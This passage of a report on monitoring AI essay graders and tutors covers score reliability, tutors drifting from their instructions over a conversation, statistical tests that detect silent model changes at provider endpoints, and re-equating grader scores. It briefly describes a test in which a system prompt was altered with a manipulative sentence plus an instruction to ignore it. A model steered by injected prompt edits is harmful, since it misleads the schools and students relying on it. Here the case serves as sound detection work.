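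A grader's dependability also depends on how much the essays differ. If a class's essays were half as spread out, their variance would be a quarter as large, and the same grader's single-run dependability would be only 0.65. A supplier that tests its tool on a deliberately varied set of essays will therefore get a higher figure than a school with a fairly uniform class.

Nothing in the formula refers to a correct score. If a grader subtracts 189 points from every essay, its dependability stays exactly the same. For a grader whose only faults are a constant bias $b$ and random variation, the average squared error is

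$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replication}}}{k}$$

and averaging reduces only the second term. For the harshest grader in the essay study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, $b$ is −189. With the panel's typical replication variance, its error (the square root of this expression) would be 194 points for one run and 191 for an average of three. No number of runs would bring it below 189. Its measured error with three runs was larger still, at 243 points, since it also disagreed with the human scores about which essays were better.

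Averaging repeated runs also did little to bring scores closer to human scores on the geometry exams. Schaus and Ronval found that single runs differed from the human scores by 1.88 to 2.01 points on average, and that the mean of all four runs differed by 1.87. Each run's average was about a point below the human average of 16.18. Repeated runs are worthwhile if students might otherwise get different marks for the same work, or if a monitor needs less noise. A supplier needs trusted human scores to correct a bias.

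The dependability formula leaves out another source of uncertainty, which is the choice of task. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, used a method that splits the variance of scores into more parts. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails, and two trained humans and seven language models scored all 120 texts. Because every rater scored every student on every task, the researchers could estimate separate variances for students, tasks, raters and the interactions between them. The reliability of a student's average over $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters is then

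$$\frac{\sigma^2_{s}}{\sigma^2_{s} + \sigma^2_{st}/n_t + \sigma^2_{sr}/n_r + \sigma^2_{str}/(n_t n_r)}$$

where $s$ stands for students, $t$ for tasks and $r$ for raters. The term $\sigma^2_{st}$, for example, reflects students who do better on one task than on another. (Differences in overall severity do not appear, because this coefficient concerns only how students rank.)

For the models' scores on emails, the four variances were 0.345, 0.433, 0.021 and 0.396. The reliability of one email's score is therefore 0.29 with one model scoring, compared with 0.53 with one human. If an unlimited number of models scored that email, the last two variances would drop to zero, but reliability would reach only 0.44 because students' performance depends so much on which email they had to write. Two emails scored by one model would also give a reliability of 0.44.

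The seven models also differed in which task they scored more harshly. A drift check that uses one essay question in autumn and another in spring could therefore show a change in severity caused entirely by the new question.

The study is small and its models are old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0. Its raters are different models that each scored every text once, so Song and colleagues could not separate run-to-run variation from disagreement between tools. The last variance, 0.396, includes both. A supplier can separate them by running each model several times on the same texts, as Sunkavalli did. In his data, the variance from graders disagreeing about particular essays was 3,471, nearly twice the variance between runs.

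### Change within one conversation

A grader usually replies once, but a tutor may reply ten or twenty times, and its behaviour can change during the conversation. At the tenth reply, the tutor still receives its system prompt, along with all the messages since, and the prompt's instructions may have less effect than they did at the start.

*Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) tested whether a system prompt can keep a tutor's Spanish at the right level. The prompt had three versions, for beginners (A1 on the common European scale), intermediate learners (B1) and advanced learners (C1). Four small open models, from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, each played both the tutor and the student, with a separate chat history for each role. The researchers generated 30 conversations for every combination of model and level,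 360 in all. Each conversation had nine turns and began with the student writing "Hola".

The instructions had an effect. On a Spanish readability scale where higher scores mean easier text, the intermediate tutors scored 4 to 9 points below the beginners' tutors, and the advanced ones 12 to 17 points below. But as the conversations went on, these differences shrank, and replies generally became longer and harder to read at every level. A beginner would have started with suitably simple sentences and met harder ones a few minutes later.

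Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this "alignment drift". It lasts only for one conversation, because the next starts afresh with the instructions at full strength. It may also be partly a product of the simulation. The student model's brief prompt did not mention a level, so its Spanish may have become more complex and led the tutor to write more complex Spanish too. The authors acknowledge this possibility, though they do not expect human students to make a substantial difference. Readability formulas are also less reliable for short chat messages than for the longer texts they were designed for.

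If instructions kept losing force, long tutoring sessions would be hopeless. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that the departures level off instead. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for behaviour that stays true to the original goal. At each turn $t$, they calculated the divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

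$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \log \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t(y)$ is the probability that the tested model gives to token $y$, and $p_t(y)$ is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives it. The divergence is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit.

In one experiment, the models had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user made requests that conflicted with those instructions, such as asking for a personal anecdote. This resembles a student repeatedly asking a tutor for the answer. In another experiment, the models played customers with fixed goals dealing with a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated in both experiments but did not keep growing.

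The researchers interpret this as an equilibrium, with a force that pulls the model back whenever it strays too far. The data support such a force less well than they support the claim that divergence levels off. The researchers' evidence for the force is that a high divergence at one turn tends to be followed by a fall. In a regression of the change in divergence on its current level, the slope for the models without reminders was between about −1.0 and −1.4, but unrelated random fluctuations around a constant level would also give a slope of −1.

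Reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6–12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the rewriting experiment, however, the larger Llama model's estimated long-run divergence rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. Dongre and colleagues report noticeably larger reductions elsewhere in the paper, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

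Neither study involved a real student or a current leading model, and the newest systems may follow their instructions for longer. A supplier can find out by testing its own tutor in conversations as long as its students'. Even the possibility that a tutor follows its instructions less closely as a conversation goes on affects how one designs a probe, the fixed input that a monitor sends repeatedly.

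Suppose a tutor's readability score starts at 100 and falls by 2 points with each reply. It averages 98 over a three-reply conversation and 92 over a nine-reply one. If students have longer conversations in the spring, the average falls by up to 6 points even though nobody has changed the tutor. A monitor avoids this false alarm by comparing replies at the same turn number across dates, such as third replies in September with third replies in March.

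Probes also need several turns, because a change may affect only the later ones. A supplier might remove a reminder that its software used to insert at turn 4, or a new model might withhold the answer at first but give it after the fifth request. A probe with one question and one reply would miss both changes.

Multi-turn probes are noisier than single questions because a small difference in the first reply can change the rest of the conversation. The supplier therefore has to run each conversation several times on each date. An unusual start affects all nine replies in a conversation, so they are not independent measurements. For estimating uncertainty, 30 conversations of nine turns count as 30 observations at each turn, not as 270 independent observations.

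## Detecting that the model at an endpoint has changed

Replies vary from run to run, so one unusual reply is weak evidence of a new model. A supplier needs to collect a sample of replies on each of two dates and use a two-sample test to judge whether both samples could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this kind of test to language models. For a fixed set of prompts, let *P* be the endpoint's probabilities for every possible reply on the first date and *Q* the same on the second. The test assumes that *P* = *Q* and rejects that assumption if the samples differ by more than chance can plausibly explain.

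The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. A permutation test estimates it by pooling the replies from both dates, randomly splitting them into two groups of the original sizes many times, and calculating the difference between the groups each time. If 4 of 1,000 splits give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.004, and a tester who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms concludes that the endpoint has changed.

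This procedure works for almost any measure of difference. The measure determines how small a change the test can detect and how much the test costs to run.

### Repeating a benchmark

The most familiar approach is to ask the model questions with known answers on two dates, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method against existing methods, including a version of this one that uses 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra, each asked ten times per date. This version takes the absolute difference between the two dates in the share of correct answers to each question, then averages these differences over all the questions. A model that improved on ten questions and got worse on ten others could keep the same total score, but this average would rise.

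The main advantage of a benchmark is that a change in score is easy to interpret, such as a fall in a mathematics tutor's algebra scores. But the score does not change when one wrong answer replaces another, and long questions cost money each time they are run. DailyBench, which ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing whole replies

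Gao and colleagues' test needs no correct answers. The endpoint continues 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, about ten times each, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens per reply. For any two replies to the same snippet, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character. If $\bar m_{11}$ and $\bar m_{22}$ are the average counts for pairs from the same date, and $\bar m_{12}$ is the average for pairs from different dates, the statistic is (apart from a scaling factor)

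$$D = \bar m_{11} + \bar m_{22} - 2\,\bar m_{12}$$

Suppose replies from the same date match at 20 positions on average, and replies from different dates at 17. Then *D* is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had altered, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits. Its power was much lower when the loss of precision was mildest. It detected every replacement of one model by another, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. It also detected training on computer code from changes in the model's Wikipedia continuations, so a supplier's probes don't have to resemble schoolwork.

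In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 did not match those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the 11 may have been running the published weights, because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that different serving software can make the same model fail this test. Comparing an endpoint's outputs with its own earlier outputs avoids that problem, unless the provider has updated the software in between.

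Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, have the model write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and reduce each text to one number, such as its word count or how positive its wording is. They then compare two samples using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For word count, the test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, one per sample, which show the share of texts with at most 50 words, at most 51 words, and so on. Word count worked as well as much more elaborate measures. When the samples had 11,000 texts each and differed by 3 percentage points in the share written by a second model, the test on word count detected the difference 97% of the time.

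The same approach can detect an edited system prompt. Dima and colleagues added a sentence telling Llama 3 that it was the darkest and saddest model ever, and an instruction to ignore that sentence. Across 3,000 book reviews, average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A sentence calling the model the brightest and happiest ever also lowered sentiment, to 0.48, although its wording suggests the opposite effect. The test detected both edits.

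### Log-probability tracking

Comparing replies is expensive because each token is only one draw from the model's probabilities. Some endpoints also return the probabilities themselves, as natural logarithms, for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Chauvin and colleagues' method, log-probability tracking, uses these numbers. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log-probabilities. They fluctuate slightly between identical requests because of rounding, so the tester repeats the request and averages. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the mean log-probabilities of token *i* on the two dates, and *n* is the number of different tokens returned, the statistic is

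$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here is an invented example with three tokens.

| Token | Mean log-probability before | After | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.51 (60%) | −0.60 (55%) | 0.09 |
| "It" | −1.20 (30%) | −1.11 (33%) | 0.09 |
| "What" | −2.30 (10%) | −2.12 (12%) | 0.18 |

*S* is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.18) / 3 = 0.12. A permutation test shows whether 0.12 is unusual. With ten requests per date, the tester repeatedly shuffles the 20 sets of log-probabilities between the two dates and recalculates *S* each time. If the rounding noise is around 0.01, hardly any shuffle will reach 0.12, and 20 requests are enough to detect the change. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 1,800 replies from each date for an 80% chance of detecting the same shift at the 5% level.

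To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes an open model and makes 58 altered versions of it by training it a little further, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. The alterations range from drastic changes to a single training step on one conversation. They applied the benchmark to five models with half a billion to eight billion weights.

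The area under the curve (AUC) in the table below is the probability that a method's statistic is higher when it compares the original model with an altered version than when it compares the original model with itself. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Requests in one hourly pass | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly passes for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
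| Algebra benchmark | 100 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The prices are those of GPT-4.1. The accuracy interval for log-probability tracking overlaps with the benchmark's, so the difference in accuracy is much less certain than the difference in cost. The study compared versions using ten passes from each, so a monitor that makes one pass an hour needs ten hours to collect a new sample. All three methods did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of further training that takes less compute and changes the model far less per step. The models tested were also much smaller than those behind most commercial tutors.

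### Inputs on which two tokens are almost tied

Most endpoints do not return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues requested them from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and got them from 164 (23%). *DiFR* (2025) describes another method, which compares an endpoint's tokens with the probabilities from a copy of the model that the tester runs. A supplier that rents a closed model cannot use this method because it has no copy to run.

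*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that detects model changes from the output text alone. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, rounding noise determines which of them the model returns, so the first token varies between requests. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then always returns the same first token.

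Low temperature makes this sensitive. Suppose that a change to the model turns a tie into 50.25% against 49.75%. At temperature 1, nobody would notice. At temperature 0.001, the ratio between the two probabilities rises from 1.01 to 1.01 to the power of 1,000, so the favourite appears about 21,000 times as often as its rival. For two tokens, the paper's formula for how detectable a small change is comes down to

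$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the leading token's probability at temperature $T$, and $\delta$ is how much the change alters the gap between the two tokens' log-probabilities. In a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at ¼, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. If one token is clearly ahead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $T^2$ does, and the ratio falls to zero. An ordinary prompt at temperature zero is therefore a poor detector of small changes.

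To set up B3IT, the tester sends very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps five that produce more than one first token. The tester then sends each of the five 50 times and records the share of responses that start with each token. At every later check, the tester sends each input three times and calculates its distance from the reference as half the sum of the absolute differences between the new and recorded shares. If the reference is half "Yes" and half "No" and the endpoint now always answers "Yes", the distance is 0.5.

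With only three samples, an unchanged endpoint where two tokens are equally likely will return the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, so a monitor with one border input would often raise false alarms. The chance that all five inputs do this at once is about one in a thousand, which is why the method averages over them.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The closest text-only alternative, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues tried 1,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 73% of them. With more prompts and some allowance for reasoning models, that rose to 78%. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so the tester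 has to repeat the search after every confirmed change.

### Suspected changes on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, starting in mid-2025. Testing each endpoint hourly at the 5% level would mean 4,536 tests and about 227 false alarms a day, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before it and reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the three-token example was 0.12, so it would not have been reported.

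They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes affected models with published weights. The rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year over the combined observation time. Fireworks AI had the highest rate, with nine changes on 14 endpoints. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Microsoft's Azure, which also hosts OpenAI models, had two on four endpoints, at least one of them on GPT-4o.

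Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, because there was no ground truth. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Because the rule was strict, most of the 37 are unlikely to be due to chance, but it probably also missed many smaller changes.

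The OpenAI endpoints showed no large changes in 6.9 years of combined observation. The average rate would have produced about six, so these endpoints do seem to have been more stable than most. But their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year, or one large change per endpoint every two or three years.

In a 23-day trial, Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 endpoints daily and found eight lasting changes. Only one is confirmed. Together AI's public changelog shows that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, an entirely different model.

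### Reasoning models

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this disrupts both of the cheapest methods. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5 models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though at least one user did get logprobs from GPT-5.1. B3IT needs a temperature close to zero, which Anthropic's newer models no longer accept. It also needs the first token the model writes, which may belong to the reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues could not use B3IT on two endpoints on Amazon's cloud service that hid the reasoning completely.

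A test from October 2026 avoids these obstacles. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick an item from a short list, such as a letter, a number or a colour. Models have strong and differing preferences when they choose "at random". The tester switches reasoning off, or sets it as low as the endpoint allows, and asks each of five such questions 1,000 times to build a reference. A later check asks each question 50 times. Invalid answers count as a category of their own. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the old and new counts and gives a p-value $p_j$. The test then combines the five values:

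$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

The tangent becomes very large when a p-value is close to zero, so a single revealing question can make the combined p-value small. If four questions each give an uninformative p-value of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with each model substituted for each of the others. For the four models they studied in most detail, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct. One check of GPT-6 Sol costs about 3.5 cents, so daily checks cost about $13 a year and hourly checks about $307.

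These experiments replaced one model with another, so they show that a supplier could detect a redirect such as Google's from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, but not how well the test would detect a small update under an unchanged name. If a tutor normally reasons before replying, the test would also run it in a mode it doesn't use. Because the probe sets the reasoning effort itself, it would miss a provider's change to a lower default.

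*One Token Is Enough* (2026) applied a similar idea to 165 models, with one token of output per request. With about 120 requests per check and a threshold set so that false alarms and missed changes were equally likely, both rates were 10.6%. A supplier that checked daily at that threshold would get about three false alarms a month from an unchanged model.

### What a school gains from these tests

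A change at the endpoint may make no difference to students. At one endpoint in the 189-endpoint study, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial edit to how the software splits text into tokens. Gao and colleagues found that a larger distance between two endpoints went with a larger gap in their accuracy on programming tasks, but distance accounted for only 39% of the variation. The size of a detected change is a poor guide to how much it matters. An alarm still justifies more expensive checks on scoring and tutoring, and Chauvin and colleagues recommend using log-probability tracking in this way.

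Important changes can also leave the endpoint unchanged. Khan Academy's edit to the Math Agent made Khanmigo give away far fewer answers without changing the main model, so sending the letter "x" straight to that model would have produced the same log-probabilities as before. These probes would also miss any edit to a supplier's system prompt, because they do not include it.

Sending the probes through the finished tutor would cover the prompt, the filters and the added tools, but it wouldn't show which of them had changed. Miao and colleagues measured how sensitive their test is to such additions by varying the instructions and settings for four unchanged models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of checks after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. GPT-6 Sol failed every check after larger changes, such as an assigned persona. A supplier that wants to monitor only the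 model has to keep everything else in the request fixed.

Few schools could run these checks themselves. Classroom products usually offer a web page but no endpoint, so a teacher would have to type in 250 questions by hand for one check like Miao and colleagues'. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an endpoint disclose which exact version runs the chatbot. None of the nine providers they studied lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one described in its published safety evaluation. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, usually through clauses about competing products. Those clauses seem aimed at rivals rather than at a supplier testing its own tutor, but a supplier should check them before testing.

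Monitoring an endpoint costs too little for a supplier to skip it on those grounds. A school can ask which endpoint its tutor uses, whether the supplier tests it for changes, and when those tests have raised an alarm. Teachers who notice that the tutor has become worse could then at least check whether their complaints began when the model changed.

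## Re-scoring fixed essays to catch shifts in grading

Endpoint tests can show that a model has changed, but not whether it now marks essays more harshly. A supplier can find out by having its tool score the same essays before and after the change. Large testing programmes have long used this method to check human raters.

### What carries over from human raters

Palermo (2022) describes how these programmes recruit, train, certify and monitor hundreds or thousands of raters, who learn to score from a rubric and example answers. Raters can still become stricter or more lenient from one year to the next. When a programme reuses a question, it therefore has the current raters score a selection of earlier answers along with the new ones. The earlier answers have not changed, so if they now get lower scores, the raters have probably become stricter. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal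 Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, call this trend scoring. If the scoring has changed too much, the programme may have to treat the question as a different one in each year, or drop it.

Drift in human scoring can be small. Measurement Inc., a test-scoring company, summarises its 2019 journal study in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*. In the study, essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

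Donoghue and Sgammato, of the testing organisation ETS, note that the same concern arises when a programme replaces one automated scoring engine with another, even an improved version of the first. The method suits models well in some respects, because they are cheap to re-test and the supplier can run the old and new versions side by side during a notice period, which is rarely possible with last year's raters. But a model can change for every student on the same day, and a supplier that rents it cannot retrain it as a programme can retrain a rater. The supplier has to revise its prompt, correct the scores afterwards or stay with the old version for as long as the provider allows.

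Soon after GPT-4 appeared, Hackl, Müller and colleagues had it repeatedly rate the same answers to macroeconomics tasks over different time spans (*Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?*, 2023). The intraclass correlations were 0.94 to 0.99, which means that ratings of the same answer varied very little compared with the differences between answers.

Pack and colleagues (2024) got a less reassuring result when they had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Claude 2 score 119 English learners' essays on two occasions. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports that GPT-4 was the most consistent with itself. But according to *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), the correlations between model and human scores fell from the first occasion to the second, which Gayed takes as a sign that model updates can make scoring less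 consistent. That may be right, but the models scored the essays only once on each occasion, so the effect of an update can't be separated from run-to-run variation. Correlations also don't measure changes in severity.

### Five version changes

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit measured severity directly. Each of the twelve graders scored the 977 Brazilian essays three times, and the panel included five pairs of older and newer models. He preregistered the study, fixing his hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

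| Change of version | Change in average score (out of 1,000) | Change in kappa with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

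If two versions were equally severe, an essay's score would be as likely to rise as to fall. Sunkavalli therefore reversed the signs of the score differences at random many times, each time recording the largest average shift among the five pairs. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of these random maximums. The maker's previous update did not predict the direction of the next shift, since Claude Sonnet first became more lenient and then much stricter.

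Sunkavalli had expected "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with human scores stays flat. He counted agreement as flat only if the whole interval for the change in kappa lay within 0.02 of zero. No pair met this condition, and kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, so the data refuted the hypothesis.

The graders' distances from the human average help explain why. Nova Lite scored 148 points below it and Nova 2 Lite only 23 below, so kappa rose. Claude Sonnet went from 56 points below to 189 below, and kappa fell. Llama went from 30 points above to 40 below, about as far from the average as before, and was the only pair whose change in kappa was inconclusive. A supplier that monitored only kappa could have missed Llama's 71-point drop.

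Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through, when its provider restricted access for accounts like Sunkavalli's. By then it had scored the Brazilian essays but not a second set in English. Sunkavalli kept the complete Brazilian scores and did not replace the model.

One author did this work on one serving platform, Amazon Bedrock. Some of the model names he used were aliases, and each comparison includes any difference in serving software as well as in the model. The preregistration is weaker than one filed with an outside registry, because the record of when he froze the protocol comes from his own files. The shifts are large enough that these limits barely weaken the main finding, but the exact sizes of the shifts may not hold for another platform, rubric or language.

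### The paired test

An anchor set is a fixed set of student work that a supplier scores again at each check. Suppose it contains *m* essays. For each essay, the supplier subtracts the old version's score from the new version's. If $\bar d$ is the mean of these differences and *s* is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{m}}$$

The denominator is the standard error of the average difference. At the 5% level, the test signals a change if the absolute value of *t* exceeds about 2.09 with 20 essays, or 1.98 with 100.

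For the earlier example of a 19-point shift and an *s* of 50, *t* will typically be about 19/11.2, or 1.7, with 20 essays. That falls short of the threshold, so the test would detect the shift only a little over a third of the time. With 100 essays, *t* is about 19/5, or 3.8. This fits Sunkavalli's results, in which only the 19-point shift needed more than 20 essays. (He tried out this monitor after registering the study, so these results are exploratory.)

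The test is sensitive because it compares each essay's new score with its earlier one. Scores from one grader in Sunkavalli's data had a standard deviation of very roughly 130 points across essays. If a supplier compared 20 essays from the autumn with 20 different ones from the spring, the difference between the two averages would be uncertain by about 41 points, compared with about 11 when re-scoring the same essays.

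To choose *m*, a supplier has to decide on the smallest shift that would matter, δ. For 80% power, it then needs approximately

$$m = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With an *s* of 50, that comes to about 54 essays for a 19-point shift and 196 for a 10-point shift. Sunkavalli's values of *s* ranged from 47 to 104, depending on which two versions were compared. At 104, a 19-point shift would need about 235 essays.

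His values are for averages of three runs per essay. With the panel's typical run-to-run variation, an *s* of 50 for three-run averages corresponds to about 71 for single runs. Scoring 20 essays three times gives an uncertainty of 11.2 points, whereas scoring 60 essays once gives 9.1 for the same number of requests. If the supplier has more essays, adding them is better than repeating runs.

A monitor based on kappa is less efficient. With 20 essays and a similar false-alarm rate, it detected even the 133-point shift only 77% of the time. It also requires human scores.

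The paired test needs only the old version's scores from before the change. A teacher could also submit twenty essays by hand through a tool's web page, so this is one of the few checks a school could run without its supplier's help.

### Changes that an average can hide

A new version of a grader can score individual essays quite differently without changing the average much. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of several models score the same proposals for machine-learning research. These proposals are very different from school essays, but an essay grader could go wrong in the same ways.

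Most of the change between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 was in the overall level, with the newer version about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. The average moved by only 0.11, which could have been chance. A paired test might therefore miss a similar change in another grader, even if weak students lost marks and strong ones gained them.

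Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a teacher who read only the comments would have had no reason to suspect the scores. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in the scores. On a set of code-review tasks, the same model still distinguished good work from bad.

Zhang and Yang recommend checking for these problems with about 200 scoring requests before a new version scores anything that matters. If more than half of the scores are identical, the supplier should not use the new version. If the two versions' rankings of the work differ more than either version's rankings do when it scores the work twice, no adjustment of the scores can restore the old order, and the supplier has to re-score the work or keep the old version. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, the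 supplier can adjust them. Zhang and Yang settled on their thresholds after seeing much of their data. They then applied the fixed rule to two more pairs of versions, one of which was GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and in both cases the result was to adjust the scores.

### Putting scores back on a common scale

Adjusting a grader's scores so that they mean the same as another set of scores is called equating, and doing it again after a version change is re-equating. The simplest method adds a constant. If the human scores on the anchor essays have the mean $\bar h$ and the grader's have the mean $\bar y$, a score *y* becomes

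$$y' = y + (\bar h - \bar y)$$

A linear mapping also corrects the spread, using the two standard deviations $s_h$ and $s_y$:

$$y' = \bar h + \frac{s_h}{s_y}\,(y - \bar y)$$

Suppose the human scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 120, and the grader's scores average 450 with a standard deviation of 80. If the grader gave an essay 490, adding the constant of 150 raises the score to 640. The linear mapping raises it to 660, which is half a standard deviation above the human average, because 490 is half a standard deviation above the grader's average.

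Sunkavalli tested these corrections on essays he had not used to fit them. The error in the table below is the square root of the average squared gap from the human scores, averaged over the graders. The last two columns are for Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap graders, at a pass mark of 600.

| Correction, fitted on 100 essays | Error (points) | Human score passes, grader fails | Human score fails, grader passes |
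|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% of all essays | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear mapping | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The equipercentile method matches the whole distribution of scores, so that the grader's top tenth lines up with the human top tenth, and so on. It has more to estimate than the other two methods, and with 100 essays it overfitted the sample. The gap between the mean offset and the linear mapping is too small to show which is better. A mean offset fitted on only ten essays provided most of the benefit, reducing the error to 167.

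After either of the two simpler corrections, Nova Lite still put 26% of all essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. The corrections removed most of the wrongful fails but created many wrongful passes, because they cannot change how the grader ranks the essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve graders is fit to make pass/fail decisions unassisted. Some of these apparent errors may instead be errors in the human scores, which came from websites that correct practice essays and include only one set of scores per essay.

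Two trained raters scored a set of English school essays, which allows a cleaner comparison. Sunkavalli used the second rater's scores as the standard, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6. The first rater failed 4% of all the essays even though the second had passed them. The uncorrected graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all the essays by the same standard, with a median of 66%.

A constant offset is also accurate only if the grader is equally strict with weak and strong work. On two of the four English essay sets, every grader was relatively more generous to weak essays than to strong ones. Another set did not show this pattern, and on the fourth it was mostly reversed. A supplier can check for this by plotting the grader's error against the quality of the anchor essays. It should judge quality by a different human score from the one used to calculate the error, because otherwise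 essays that one rater happened to overrate will look like essays that the grader underrates.

A supplier without human scores can map the new version's scores onto the old version's instead. This keeps scores comparable over time, but it also preserves any bias the old version had.

### A false decline on a dashboard

Many schools track students' average scores over the year. If a supplier switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 in the winter without converting the new scores to the old scale, Sunkavalli's figures imply that a class's average would fall by 133 points even if its writing hadn't changed. That drop is 0.74 of the standard deviation of the human scores.

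A real improvement could disappear in the same way. Suppose a class's essays deserve an average of 600 in the autumn and 640 in the spring, and the anchor essays deserve 600 throughout. With the two versions' average severities, the dashboard would receive these scores:

| | Autumn, Sonnet 4.5 | Spring, Sonnet 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class average | 544 | 451 | −93 |
| Anchor set average | 544 | 411 | −133 |
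| Class compared with anchor set | 0 | +40 | +40 |

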